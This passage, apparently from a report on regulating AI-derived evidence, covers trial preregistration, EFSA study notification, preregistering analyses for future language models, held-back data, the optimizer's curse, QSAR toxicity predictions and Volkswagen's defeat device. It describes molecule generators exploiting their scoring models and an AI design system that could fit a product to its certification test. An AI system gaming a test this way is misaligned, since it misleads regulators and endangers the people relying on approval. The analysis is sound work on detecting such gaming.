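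The reported outcomes can also change once the results are known. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. Ten negative trials appeared positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when investigators had to declare their outcomes in a public registry, two (8%) did.

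This before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin raise both possibilities and draw no causal conclusion.

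A change in what the trials measured probably doesn't explain the drop in trials showing a benefit. About half of the earlier trials listed measured outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number showing a benefit fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The timing of registration is a bigger reason to doubt that registration caused the drop. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened in 2000, so many were probably under way when their investigators registered them.

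The results within the later group are better evidence. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one, so nearly half could have reported a success if they had been free to choose their outcome.

Registration doesn't always have such an effect. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found that 58% of acupuncture trials registered in advance reported a significant main result, compared with 51% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Many researchers also register late or not at all. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined 362 trials in stomach and liver journals from 2017 to 2021. Investigators had registered 312 of them, but 63 of those only after the trial had begun. Journals often publish such trials anyway. A regulator is in a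 stronger position because it can refuse the application.

### The European rule for food safety studies

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses products such as pesticides, additives and novel foods (those hardly eaten in the EU before May 1997). Article 32b of the EU's general food law requires a company to notify EFSA of every study it commissions or carries out to support an application. The notice gives the study's title and scope, the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA, so a company that uses one can't hide a study unless the laboratory breaks the rule too.

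By law, companies must do this "without delay", which means before the starting date, according to EFSA's *The novel food application process* (2025). The duty covers studies commissioned or carried out since late March 2021, as EFSA's *Novel food application procedure* sets out.

An application that relies on a study is invalid if the company failed to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of that study, unless the company has a good reason. The company can notify EFSA late and apply again, but then waits six months before anyone checks whether the new application is valid. The same applies if the company notified EFSA of a study but left it out of the application, in which case it must submit the study and wait six months. If EFSA discovers the omission during its assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after it has all the data.

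The rule against leaving studies out does the most to prevent selective reporting. An applicant who ran five studies of a dangerous product and submitted only the one that found no harm would now have four unexplained entries in EFSA's database.

Much of the early enforcement concerned stability studies, mundane tests of how well a product keeps. Almagro and Gosálbez (2023), in *Novel Foods*, wrote that EFSA had terminated more than half of the applications for new novel foods submitted since 2021. Almost 60% of the terminations involved stability studies. Almagro and Gosálbez consult for applicants, but their explanation that companies didn't know which tests counted as studies is believable. EFSA has since confirmed that companies must notify it of stability studies, and has exempted analyses of a product's composition and physical properties. In feedback that EFSA (2024) published, Germany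 also asked whether a study starts when its director signs the plan, when someone audits the plan, or when the experiment begins. The European Ombudsman, in *How the European Commission and the European Food Safety Authority apply procedural consequences* (2024), looked into a complaint about the treatment of late notifications and found no maladministration.

EFSA's database falls short of full preregistration because a study's title and scope don't fix the outcome measure, the exclusions or the statistical test. An applicant can therefore notify every study and still choose the analysis afterwards. Laboratories outside the EU also have no duty to notify studies unless the EU has an agreement with their country. A six-month delay would hurt a small food company, but it may cost a large one less than an unfavourable study would.

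### When the applicant can run the study in private first

Registering a clinical trial works because the patients haven't been treated yet, so nobody can have seen the results. A simulation or an AI model can produce results in a few hours, so an applicant may already have them when writing the analysis plan.

Suppose a reactor developer runs twenty versions of an accident simulation, each with slightly different but defensible assumptions. It registers the version that predicts the lowest fuel temperature as its plan, then runs that version again. The regulator can confirm that the plan predates the official run, that the developer followed it exactly, and that rerunning the code gives the same answer. None of these checks reveals the other nineteen versions. An analysis of existing hospital records has the same weakness, because the applicant may have looked at the records before writing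 the plan.

Computed evidence needs more than a dated plan. Either the applicant must lack something it needs to get the result, such as the model or the data, or the regulator must have a trustworthy count of the runs.

### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose running the final analysis on a model that doesn't exist yet. A researcher develops the analysis on current language models, then preregisters it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the locked analysis on it, and only that run counts. This helps because the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to the new model, and a prompt that misleads one model often fails to mislead the next.

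They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, a model sorted 100 peer reviews of scientific papers into human-written and AI-generated. All the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct number of AI-generated reviews was zero. In the second, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had asked the people who kept the diaries to change their diet, so the second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs. A researcher who wanted to sell a diet would prefer a larger share.

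They ran both tasks on 20 models from four companies, using 11 combinations of prompt and settings. Some prompts were neutral, while others nudged the model towards the wanted answer, for instance by describing the diet as promising. A combination counted as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

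Of 23 successful manipulations in the review task, 17 (74%, 95% confidence interval 54 to 88%) failed on the next model. In the diary task, 32 of 44 (73%, 58 to 84%) failed. The researchers also followed their own protocol, preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had manipulated the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok. This result is encouraging but imprecise, since it fits a true failure rate anywhere from about 50% to 97%.

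The protocol still blocked at least 60% of manipulations when the researchers assumed a craftier opponent, who preregistered whichever configuration had worked best so far. With models from a single company it blocked at least half, though these groups were small. It also didn't hide real effects. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a second test with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days, far shorter than most approval reviews.

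Using a newer model without a prior commitment would not have reliably prevented manipulation. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be manipulated by at least one configuration, and an applicant who is free to search needs to find only one that works.

### What the remaining quarter means for a regulator

A check that misses one manipulation in four is weak by regulatory standards, since a single honest test at the 5% level produces a favourable fluke only one time in forty. The check becomes weaker if the applicant can register several plans and mention only the one that passes. If five plans each have an independent 25% chance of passing, at least one will pass 76% of the time. A regulator using this method would have to allow only one plan per question and keep the plans itself.

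The survivors in the two tasks seem to have had different causes. The threshold in the diary task was 53%, and a model guessing at random on 100 pairs of diaries would pick the second day at least 53 times in 31% of attempts. In that task, 24% of all usable runs reached the threshold, and 27% of the successful manipulations reached it again on the next model, so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely to work again. Most of these survivors were probably due to luck under a lenient threshold, which Thomas and colleagues chose to detect small shifts. Under the usual 5% test, the threshold would be 59%. Only two runs reached that, and neither configuration did so again on the next model.

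The review task is more worrying. Only 12% of all usable runs on this task crossed the threshold, but 26% of the successful manipulations crossed it again. Four of the six surviving manipulations came from prompts that gave the model ten reviews at once. With one of these prompts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each mislabelled 3% of the reviews, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 13%. A stricter threshold guards against lucky results, but a weakness that several models share can persist through two new releases. To detect such a weakness, the regulator needs answers that don't come from a model, such as a sample of items labelled by people.

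Planning to use a model that hasn't been released also conflicts with how regulators now approve AI tools. EMA accepted AIM-NASH only in one locked version, which PathAI had tested, and nobody can test a model before it comes out. The best compromise is to preregister the validation as well. The plan would specify a set of items with known answers and the score the new model must reach on them before it analyzes the real data. The protocol already allows for such tests.

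The method does not work for a model that the applicant builds itself, because the applicant decides when the next version comes out and what it has learned. The same is true of most engineering simulations. An applicant with early access to another company's unreleased model could also defeat the method. It suits a fairly narrow set of uses, mainly sorting and grading text or images with models that someone else releases to the public. The experiments covered only two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, so the method's success rate on tasks such as grading pathology slides is unknown.

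### Logging runs, holding back data and lodging code

A register of runs instead lets the applicant try whatever it likes, provided it does all its modelling on a system that automatically records the code, inputs and output of every run in a log the regulator can read. A reviewer who learns that the reported simulation was one of 340 can look at the other 339. If nearly all of them keep the fuel below its temperature limit, the choice of assumptions hardly matters, but if only a dozen do, the safety case depends on that choice. The reviewer learns more from this comparison than from dividing the significance threshold by 340, which would be far too strict for runs that differ only slightly.

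The obvious way round it is to use another computer. This is hard to prevent for a small model that runs on a laptop, but easier to prevent for a simulation that needs a supercomputer or licensed software, because the computing centre or software vendor has its own usage records. Existing registries for research plans give only partial help. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes plans public after a delay. These features can reveal surplus plans but not surplus runs.

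Held-back data gives stronger protection. The regulator, or a third party it trusts, keeps part of the data hidden from the applicant. The applicant develops its model on the rest and hands over the finished code, which the regulator runs once on the hidden part. Twenty private attempts on the open data are then not much help, because the best of them has to succeed again on data it wasn't chosen to fit. If there is no real effect, the chance of a favourable fluke goes back to 2.5%. Running five different analyses on the hidden data could raise that chance to as much as 12%, so the regulator should permit only one attempt or get fresh data for each.

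Holding back data reduces statistical power. If the regulator held back a third of the patients in the earlier 468-patient example and based its decision on them alone, the chance of detecting the 3-point benefit would fall from 90% to about 47%. Few companies would accept that loss, nor should many patients. A blinded trial doesn't need held-back data anyway, since nobody can compare the treatment groups until the trial ends. The practice makes more sense for large collections of medical images, toxicity results or hospital records, but it works only if the applicant can't get the hidden data elsewhere. Holding back results already published in a journal hides very little, since the model may have learned from them.

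Lodging the analysis code in advance is the cheapest remedy. Written plans leave gaps that show up only when someone programs them, such as how to handle a patient with two visits on the same day. To write working code, the applicant has to settle such cases. The applicant can test the code on data with the treatment labels shuffled, which checks that it runs properly without revealing the drug's effect. A company worried about secrecy can lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character, and hand over the code later. The deposit should include the software versions and any random seeds. It should also include the AI model, or the vendor's promise to keep that version available, because otherwise nobody may be able to rerun the analysis a year later.

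Lodging the analysis code before the blind is lifted should be standard in trials. Computed evidence needs another safeguard as well, because lodged code doesn't prove that the applicant hadn't already run it on the real data. Holding back data is usually the best option because the regulator then controls the only run that counts. Where no suitable data exist to hold back, as with many accident simulations, a run log on controlled machines is the practical choice. The regulator can also ask the applicant to predict the outcome of a new experiment before anyone performs it.

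### Leaving room to explore

Researchers often object that locked analysis plans discourage discovery. Some of the most useful findings in medicine were surprises, and an AI system that can try ten thousand analyses may find a pattern no one had planned to look for. A rule that made companies ignore such patterns would be bad.

Preregistration separates confirmatory analysis, which tests the claim in the plan, from exploratory analysis, which looks for new claims. The applicant can explore freely before it locks the plan and again after the confirmatory result is in, but it can't present an exploratory finding as though it had predicted it. Insilico kept to the normal order with rentosertib, following up a promising lung-function result from its small trial with a larger trial.

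Plans sometimes have to change for good reasons, such as a scanner breaking or a vendor withdrawing a model halfway through a study. The applicant should date the change, explain it, and say whether anyone had seen results by then. Where possible, it should also report the original analysis. If the drug appears to work only under the revised analysis, the reviewer should treat that result as exploratory.

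Findings of harm need different treatment. An applicant that finds an unexpected rise in liver failure while exploring its data can't dismiss it just because liver failure wasn't in the plan. The rise may well be a fluke, especially if an AI system checked thousands of possible side effects to find it. The applicant should still investigate it and tell the regulator how many side effects the system checked.

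## Checking whether a product was designed against its own test

Even if a company locks its analysis plan and logs every run, its evidence may mislead because of the earlier search it used to choose the product. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 molecules, a model predicts how toxic each one is, and the company develops the molecule with the lowest predicted toxicity. If the company later submits that prediction as evidence of safety, the regulator learns very little. Some molecule had to have the lowest prediction, and this one probably did partly because the model underestimated its toxicity.

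The same thing happens when an analyst picks the best of many analyses of fixed data, but here the selection changes the product. Chemists have always chosen among candidates, but usually only dozens or hundreds. A generator paired with a fast predictor can screen millions, and many generators learn from the scores as they go, so they drift towards candidates the predictor overrates.

### How large the error gets

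A candidate's score is S = T + e, where T is its true quality and e is the predictor's error. We assume for now that all N candidates are equally good and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The score of a randomly picked candidate is right on average, but the candidate with the highest score is the one with the largest error.

That largest error is below xσ only if all N errors are, which has probability

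Φ(x)^N,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. For 100 candidates, this probability reaches one half at x = 2.46. The average of the largest error, worked out from the same distribution, is 2.51σ.

| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement in the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86σ |

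The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates the company scored, so a reviewer needs only a rough count. A good estimate of σ matters much more.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. It weakens when the candidates differ more in true value, because the best one then tends to get the highest score. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighbouring options are 1σ apart, the winner's score overstates its true value by 0.54σ on average. When they are 3σ apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.07σ, and the best option wins 98% of the time.

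Now let true quality vary normally around a mean μ with variance τ². The scores have variance τ² + σ², of which only τ² reflects real differences. On average, the same fraction of a candidate's lead over the mean is real:

expected T = μ + (S − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

N doesn't appear in the formula. A larger search matters only because it turns up a more extreme S.

Suppose a company uses a model to predict the potency of 10,000 molecules on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference. The predictions average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors on molecules it hasn't seen have a standard deviation of 0.8. Real differences account for 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 of the variance in the predictions. The top-scoring molecule will have a predicted potency of about 8.85, but its expected true value is 5 + 3.85 × 0.36, or 6.4. It is probably about 300 times less potent than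 the model predicts, but still about 24 times more potent than the average candidate, so the search was worth doing.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and about as large as the ones the company measured. Similar molecules tend to share errors, which makes the search effectively smaller. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the top prediction among 10,000 equally good candidates is too high by 2.7σ instead of 3.9σ. But a search often leaves the region where the predictor had good data, and errors outside that region can be far larger than the ones the company measured.

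The formula also assumes that the scores haven't already been discounted. A well-fitted model pulls its predictions towards the average when its data are weak, and discounting them again would overcorrect. To check whether the scores need a discount, the applicant can plot measured values against predictions for molecules the model hasn't seen. If the slope is 1, predictions for similar molecules need no further discount. If it is 0.4, only about 40% of a predicted advantage is real.

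Companies have reason to make such corrections for their own decisions. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested one at Meta and report that it left less bias than existing methods.

### Generators that exploited their scoring models

Renz and colleagues (2019) ran an early experiment on this problem in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*. They took three small datasets of molecules tested against a protein, split each in half, and trained three models to predict which molecules were active. The first model guided a molecule generator. The second learned from the same half of the data but started from a different random seed, and the third learned from the other half. As the search went on, the first model's scores for the generated molecules climbed, while the other two models' scores lagged far behind and sometimes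 fell.

The generator may not be the only cause of the gap. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment but first compared the models on molecules that none of them had been trained on, and found that their scores already differed. In the dataset for EGFR, a protein that several cancer drugs block, the molecules that the guiding model rated highest (0.5 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1) scored below 0.2 on the model trained on the other half. When the researchers built models whose scores matched beforehand, and started the generators from similar molecules, the gap largely disappeared.

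This is a fair defence of the generators, but it doesn't make the winning score more trustworthy. A molecule that tops a fixed list gets there partly by luck, just as one from a generator does. A comparison made before the search can show a reviewer how misleading the scores will be. Agreement between models wasn't enough to give good molecules, though. Even in the repaired experiment, some generated structures had repeated nitrogen-rich rings and chains joined by sulphur-sulphur bonds, which no chemist would want.

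More recently, *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (Medina and Janet, 2026) measured this overstatement. At AstraZeneca, Medina and Janet used a model trained on 800 molecules to guide a generator of EGFR blockers, then checked the results with a model trained on 36,220. The guiding model overstated potency by about 0.9 logarithmic units, or roughly eightfold. The gap widened during the search, as the guiding model's scores kept rising and the checking model's did not. Half of the predicted hits passed the check. When the generator gave less weight to the guiding model's more uncertain predictions, three-quarters passed.

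The larger model is a weak check because the 800 molecules were a random sample of the same 36,220. Both models would have learned any systematic error in that set, so the real overstatement could be greater.

Another way to limit the problem is to keep the search near the training data. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) designed EGFR drugs for potency, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. When the search was unrestricted, all the predicted scores improved, but the molecules became less like the training data and stopped resembling known EGFR drugs. The researchers then rejected any molecule that was too unlike its nearest neighbour in each model's training data. This kept the molecules within each model's applicability domain, the range of inputs for which its predictions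 are reliable. The new designs had the core structure typical of EGFR drugs and included an approved drug, even though the researchers had removed approved EGFR drugs from the training data.

A standard benchmark for crystal generators counts a crystal as a success if it is stable or nearly so, differs from the generator's other outputs and is missing from a large database. In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for much the same qualities, and its success rate rose from 13.4% to 37.6%. But 53.5% of the successes were single elements, such as magnesium, with the atoms packed in a new arrangement. Without them the rate was about 17.5%, a small gain. When the researchers penalised single-element structures, the generator reached 45.5% with almost none of them. They also spot-checked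 67 stability claims using density functional theory, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that played no part in the reward, and confirmed 63.

That last result is encouraging because it shows that a search can find real improvements once people close the loopholes. But the researchers found each loophole only after the generator had used it. An earlier reward led the generator to lithium-oxygen compositions whose stability the energy model greatly overestimated.

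Scores based on physics have loopholes too. Docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a review of AI drug design, warns that a generator may add long, flexible chains to a molecule, which touch more of the protein and raise the docking score but make a worse drug. In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024), a generator that optimised docking alone produced heavy, greasy molecules, which tend to dissolve poorly and bind to many proteins.

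### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars, though not designed by AI, show how closely a manufacturer can fit a product to its certification test. The US laboratory emissions test runs a car on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected this kind of test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

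Volkswagen's software detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports, citing EPA's violation notice. The cars would therefore have passed every time the official test was repeated. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, notes that neither the manufacturer's required tests of cars already on the road nor EPA's laboratory checks, which cover a few dozen vehicles a year, revealed a problem.

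The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, hired West Virginia University researchers to measure emissions during real driving. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on motorways, city streets and a mountain road in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 on these routes, and another by 5 to 20. In the laboratory, both had emitted about half the limit or less. The researchers had warmed up the engines before the road tests, so cold engines couldn't explain the difference. The third car met the limit except on the mountain road, which suggests that a diesel car could comply in most ordinary driving.

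Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that three cars could not prove anything about a whole fleet, but their results gave the regulators a reason to investigate. Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and said a recall would fix it. It admitted to the devices in September 2015, after EPA and the California Air Resources Board demanded an explanation, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. EPA told manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for such devices.

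An AI design system could produce a milder version of Volkswagen's deliberate cheat without anyone intending it. If engineers scored engine settings only on fuel use and on emissions during the official test schedule, nothing in the AI's search would keep emissions low on hills or at speeds the schedule leaves out. The engineers might not know, since the product would pass every test they had.

The official test was a physical measurement, normally the best kind of evidence, but it failed because Volkswagen knew the test conditions in advance. A regulator can guard against this by varying the conditions within the product's intended use and not telling the applicant the details until the test.

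### What to ask the applicant

The list of every model behind the evidence shows whether a predictor that guided the design also supplies part of the proof. For each predictor that helped choose the product, even if it only filtered out bad candidates, the applicant should also report how many candidates it scored and how the scores were spread.

A checking model is no longer independent if the company uses it to choose which candidate to submit. Suppose a company tests ten equally good finalists with a model that had no part in the design, then submits the one with the best result. On average, that result overstates the candidate's quality by 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error. The company should name its final candidate before it runs the check, or report the results for all ten.

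If a predictor guided the design, it is safest to exclude its score from the proof. If the remaining evidence isn't enough, the reviewer can discount the score with the formula above, as long as the product resembles the molecules on which the applicant measured the model's errors. For a product unlike those molecules, nobody has a good value for σ, so it's better to exclude the score. A toxicity model can meet a regulator's general requirements for toxicity predictions and still be unreliable for a molecule that the company chose because it scored well.

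An applicant can do much of this checking before filing. *OLEDLM* (2026), which describes a system that designs molecules for display screens, tested the system's predictor on 500 held-out molecules and then checked the finished designs with density functional theory. It also found that, without a penalty for invalid output, 11.5% of the system's outputs did not describe a valid molecule, yet the predictor still gave some of these good scores.

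### Why a separate model may not be enough

A second model trained on separate data is useful to the extent that it makes different errors. Say both models have errors of standard deviation σ, with a correlation of ρ between them. If the search has selected an error of 3.85σ in the guiding model, the second model's expected error on the same product is

ρ × 3.85σ.

The second model gives a fair estimate of the product's quality if the two models' errors are unrelated, but it still overstates that quality by 2.3σ if the errors have a correlation of 0.6.

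The applicant can estimate ρ by running both models on measured molecules that neither was trained on, then correlating their errors. The estimate may be too low, because chemists have mostly measured familiar kinds of molecules, and two models are more likely to fail together on an unfamiliar one.

Separately built models can make the same errors because they share a public database, but also because their developers may encode molecules in the same way, leaving both models unable to tell two mirror-image forms apart. Checking a model with a more accurate method doesn't help if both lack the same facts. Scientists judge a crystal's stability by comparing it with known competing compounds, and Prakash and colleagues checked 21 structures for which few competitors were known. The energies from density functional theory closely matched the faster model's, but they couldn't show that the structures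 were stable, because the comparison was missing the same competitors. Nearly a quarter of the final generator's successes had this weakness.

A new physical measurement of the finished product is better evidence than another model's prediction, but the type of measurement matters. Some molecules glow or clump together in a laboratory test and look active when they aren't. If the predictor learned from that test, the search may find more of these molecules, and repeating the test will repeat the error. A test that works on a different principle would reveal the error.

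Screening out toxic candidates gives a developer a safer product, but the developer can't count that screening again as proof. Companies could object that these rules penalize good practice, because a careful developer that screens with every good model it has will have none left to cite. Holding back data for an independent model also weakens the design model, which is a serious drawback when only a few hundred measurements exist, as Langevin and colleagues point out.

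A regulator could avoid part of this burden by keeping its own model, trained on data it doesn't release. As with held-back data, it would have to limit applicants' attempts, or they could design against that model too.

### When reuse does no harm

Using the same predictor to design a product and to test it is harmless when the case for approval doesn't depend on that test. Rentosertib's developer could have used a badly flawed model to choose the molecule, and the Phase 3 trial would still be a fair test of whether patients breathe better. Reuse is also harmless for quantities that can be calculated exactly, such as molecular weight, because a search has no error to exploit.

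A large safety margin can also make reuse acceptable. Suppose a predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 units, and the best of a million candidates is predicted to clear the safety limit by 3 units. Even if all the candidates were equally good, the prediction would overstate the winner's margin by about 1.5 units on average, leaving half of it. The applicant must show that the errors stay that small for molecules like the winner, ideally by making and measuring several high-scoring designs, including some it doesn't plan to sell.

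## Judging computer predictions offered in place of toxicity tests

A toxicity prediction can mislead even if the company never used the model to design its product. REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)* sets out four conditions that must all be met before a company can submit a QSAR result instead of a test under REACH. The model must be scientifically valid, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the result must be adequate for the decision, and the company must document the method. Most of the work is deciding whether a particular prediction meets these conditions.

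### From structure to prediction

A QSAR model describes a molecule with numbers and relates them to the results of past tests. ACD/Labs' *QMRF Ames Test* documents a model of the Ames test, in which laboratory staff expose bacteria to a substance and count how many mutate. The software counts the copies of each small fragment in a molecule, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds up the results:

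ln(p/(1 − p)) = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + c.

Here p is the probability of a positive test, f₁ is the number of copies of the first fragment, a₁ is that fragment's weight, and c is a constant. Suppose c is −2, a nitro group on a benzene ring has a weight of 2.5, and a sulphonic acid group has a weight of −1.5 (all invented numbers). A molecule with neither group has a 12% chance of testing positive. Adding the nitro group raises the chance to 62%, and adding the acid group as well lowers it to 27%.

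A neural network may learn its own description of the molecule instead of counting fragments, but it still depends on past tests. Either kind of model has little basis for a prediction when a molecule contains a feature that was missing from its training data.

Read-across can sometimes fill that gap. *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes two impurities from the manufacture of a drug, cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine and its oxide. A statistical model predicted that neither would cause mutations, but both were outside its applicability domain because of their phosphorus group. Triphenylphosphine and its oxide have the same group and differ only in having a benzene ring in place of the cyclohexyl ring. Both had tested negative in the Ames test, so the assessors concluded that the impurities weren't mutagenic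 either.

This inference depends on the assumption that the cyclohexyl ring makes no difference, so a reviewer should ask whether the ring, or anything the body turns it into, could react with DNA. The same comparison would be poor evidence about harm to a fetus, because two molecules can be alike for one hazard and different for another. For this reason, staff at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) ignore numerical similarity scores and ask whether the comparison makes sense for the effect in question, according to ECHA's 2024 answers to companies, *OECD QSAR Assessment Framework in REACH dossier evaluation*.

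Applicants also choose which similar substances to show. Amberg and colleagues consider it valid to discount a mutagenic substance if some other part of its structure probably explains the result. That is often right, but it also lets applicants dismiss inconvenient data. The file should list every similar substance the search found and give the reason for leaving any out.

### What the OECD framework asks for

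The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a common checklist for regulators, the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023). The framework assesses the model and the prediction separately, because a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction for a particular substance.

A model needs a defined endpoint, meaning the exact property it predicts. "Breaks down in the environment" is too vague. A model trained on how long a substance takes to begin breaking down can't show how long it takes to break down completely. The quality of the tests behind the training data matters too, but assessors can rarely check them one by one and often have to rely on the developer's account of how the data were selected.

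The algorithm must be unambiguous so that someone else can get the same answer. To do so, they need the software version, the settings and the exact molecular structure that the user entered. Some molecules switch between two forms, and a model may give a different result for each, so a user could also report selectively by choosing which form to enter. A regulator may still accept a model whose vendor keeps the algorithm secret if the regulator's own staff can run the software.

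The developer must also define the model's applicability domain, the range of substances for which its predictions are reliable. OECD doesn't prescribe a method for this, and ECHA will accept a prediction for a substance slightly outside the domain if the model predicts closely related substances well. Negative results from rule-based models need particular care. These models look for structural alerts, which are fragments that chemists associate with harm, and finding none may only mean that nobody has studied the relevant fragment. ECHA doesn't accept the absence of alerts alone as proof of safety.

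Performance measures should cover both how well the model fits its training data and how well it predicts the toxicity of substances it hasn't seen. OECD warns of data leakage, in which developers use the substances reserved for testing to choose or tune the model, making it seem more accurate than it is. A good average can also hide poor performance on one type of chemical. The most useful check is therefore how well the model predicts toxicity for substances similar to the one under review, preferably ones outside its training data.

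The OECD asks for a plausible mechanism for a prediction where possible. Binding to proteins is a known cause of skin allergy, so if a substance binds to proteins and a model predicts no allergy, the applicant should explain the conflict.

Two standard forms separate evidence about the model from evidence about the prediction. The developer fills in a model reporting format, which many users can share. The user fills in a prediction reporting format for each substance, showing that the input is correct, the substance is within the model's domain, the prediction is reliable, and the prediction answers the regulator's question. An accurate prediction can still fail to answer that question. For example, if a rule depends on whether a substance's solubility is above or below 0.10 mg/L, an uncertain prediction of 0.09 doesn't establish that the solubility is below the limit.

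The assessor grades the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high, but the OECD sets no minimum accuracy. ECHA said in 2024 that it had no legal basis for rejecting a prediction solely because the model performed poorly, although poor models usually had other faults it could cite. It was considering setting minimum values for model performance.

ECHA judges AI models by the same criteria as older models and has accepted some AI predictions. It told companies not to submit ChatGPT's answers about whether a substance is toxic, because those answers may be made up and may change from one day to the next.

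### Two models in place of an Ames test

Drug regulators go furthest in accepting predictions for impurities, traces of other chemicals left by a medicine's manufacture or decay. Companies often can't isolate enough of an impurity to test it. Regulators and drug companies agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose M7 guideline covers mutagenic impurities. *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals* (Honma, 2025) describes M7 as the first international guideline to accept QSAR predictions in place of a biological test for a risk to human health.

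The company must use two models, one rule-based and one statistical, to predict whether an impurity is mutagenic. If neither predicts that it is, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without testing it. If the predictions conflict or are unclear, the company needs an expert review or an Ames test. An impurity that is still suspected of being mutagenic is normally limited to 1.5 micrograms a day, a dose that should add less than one in 100,000 to a patient's lifetime risk of cancer. Some chemical families, including the nitrosamines, are potent enough to need tighter limits.

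If each of the two models misses a share m of mutagens, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If two models each miss 20% of the 170 mutagens in a batch of 1,000 impurities, about 7 mutagens get past both when the misses are independent. About 20 get past when the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 34 when the models always fail together, the same number as with one model. Even models of different types can share the gaps in public test data.

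Amberg and colleagues tested two models on 15,886 chemicals from private collections, most of which the developers wouldn't have seen. About 17% of the chemicals were mutagenic in the Ames test. That share was about 60% when both models gave a positive result within their domains, and about 8% when both gave a negative one.

That 8% is higher than the worked example suggests. If each model in the example also cleared 85% of the harmless impurities, mutagens would make up only 1% of the impurities that passed both, or 5% if the models always failed together. The real models therefore probably each missed well over 20% of mutagens, though we can't tell from the 8% alone how much their errors overlapped.

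The models have improved since then. Honma reports that in 2014 they detected fewer than half of the mutagens among novel chemicals, and that many tools now average about 85% accuracy. But accuracy is a poor measure when most chemicals are harmless. In the private collections, a program that labelled every chemical safe would have been 83% accurate. A reviewer should ask for the share of mutagens the model misses.

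Even an 8% chance of error may be tolerable for a trace impurity, because patients take so little of it. The same error rate would be much harder to accept for a food additive that people eat by the gram.

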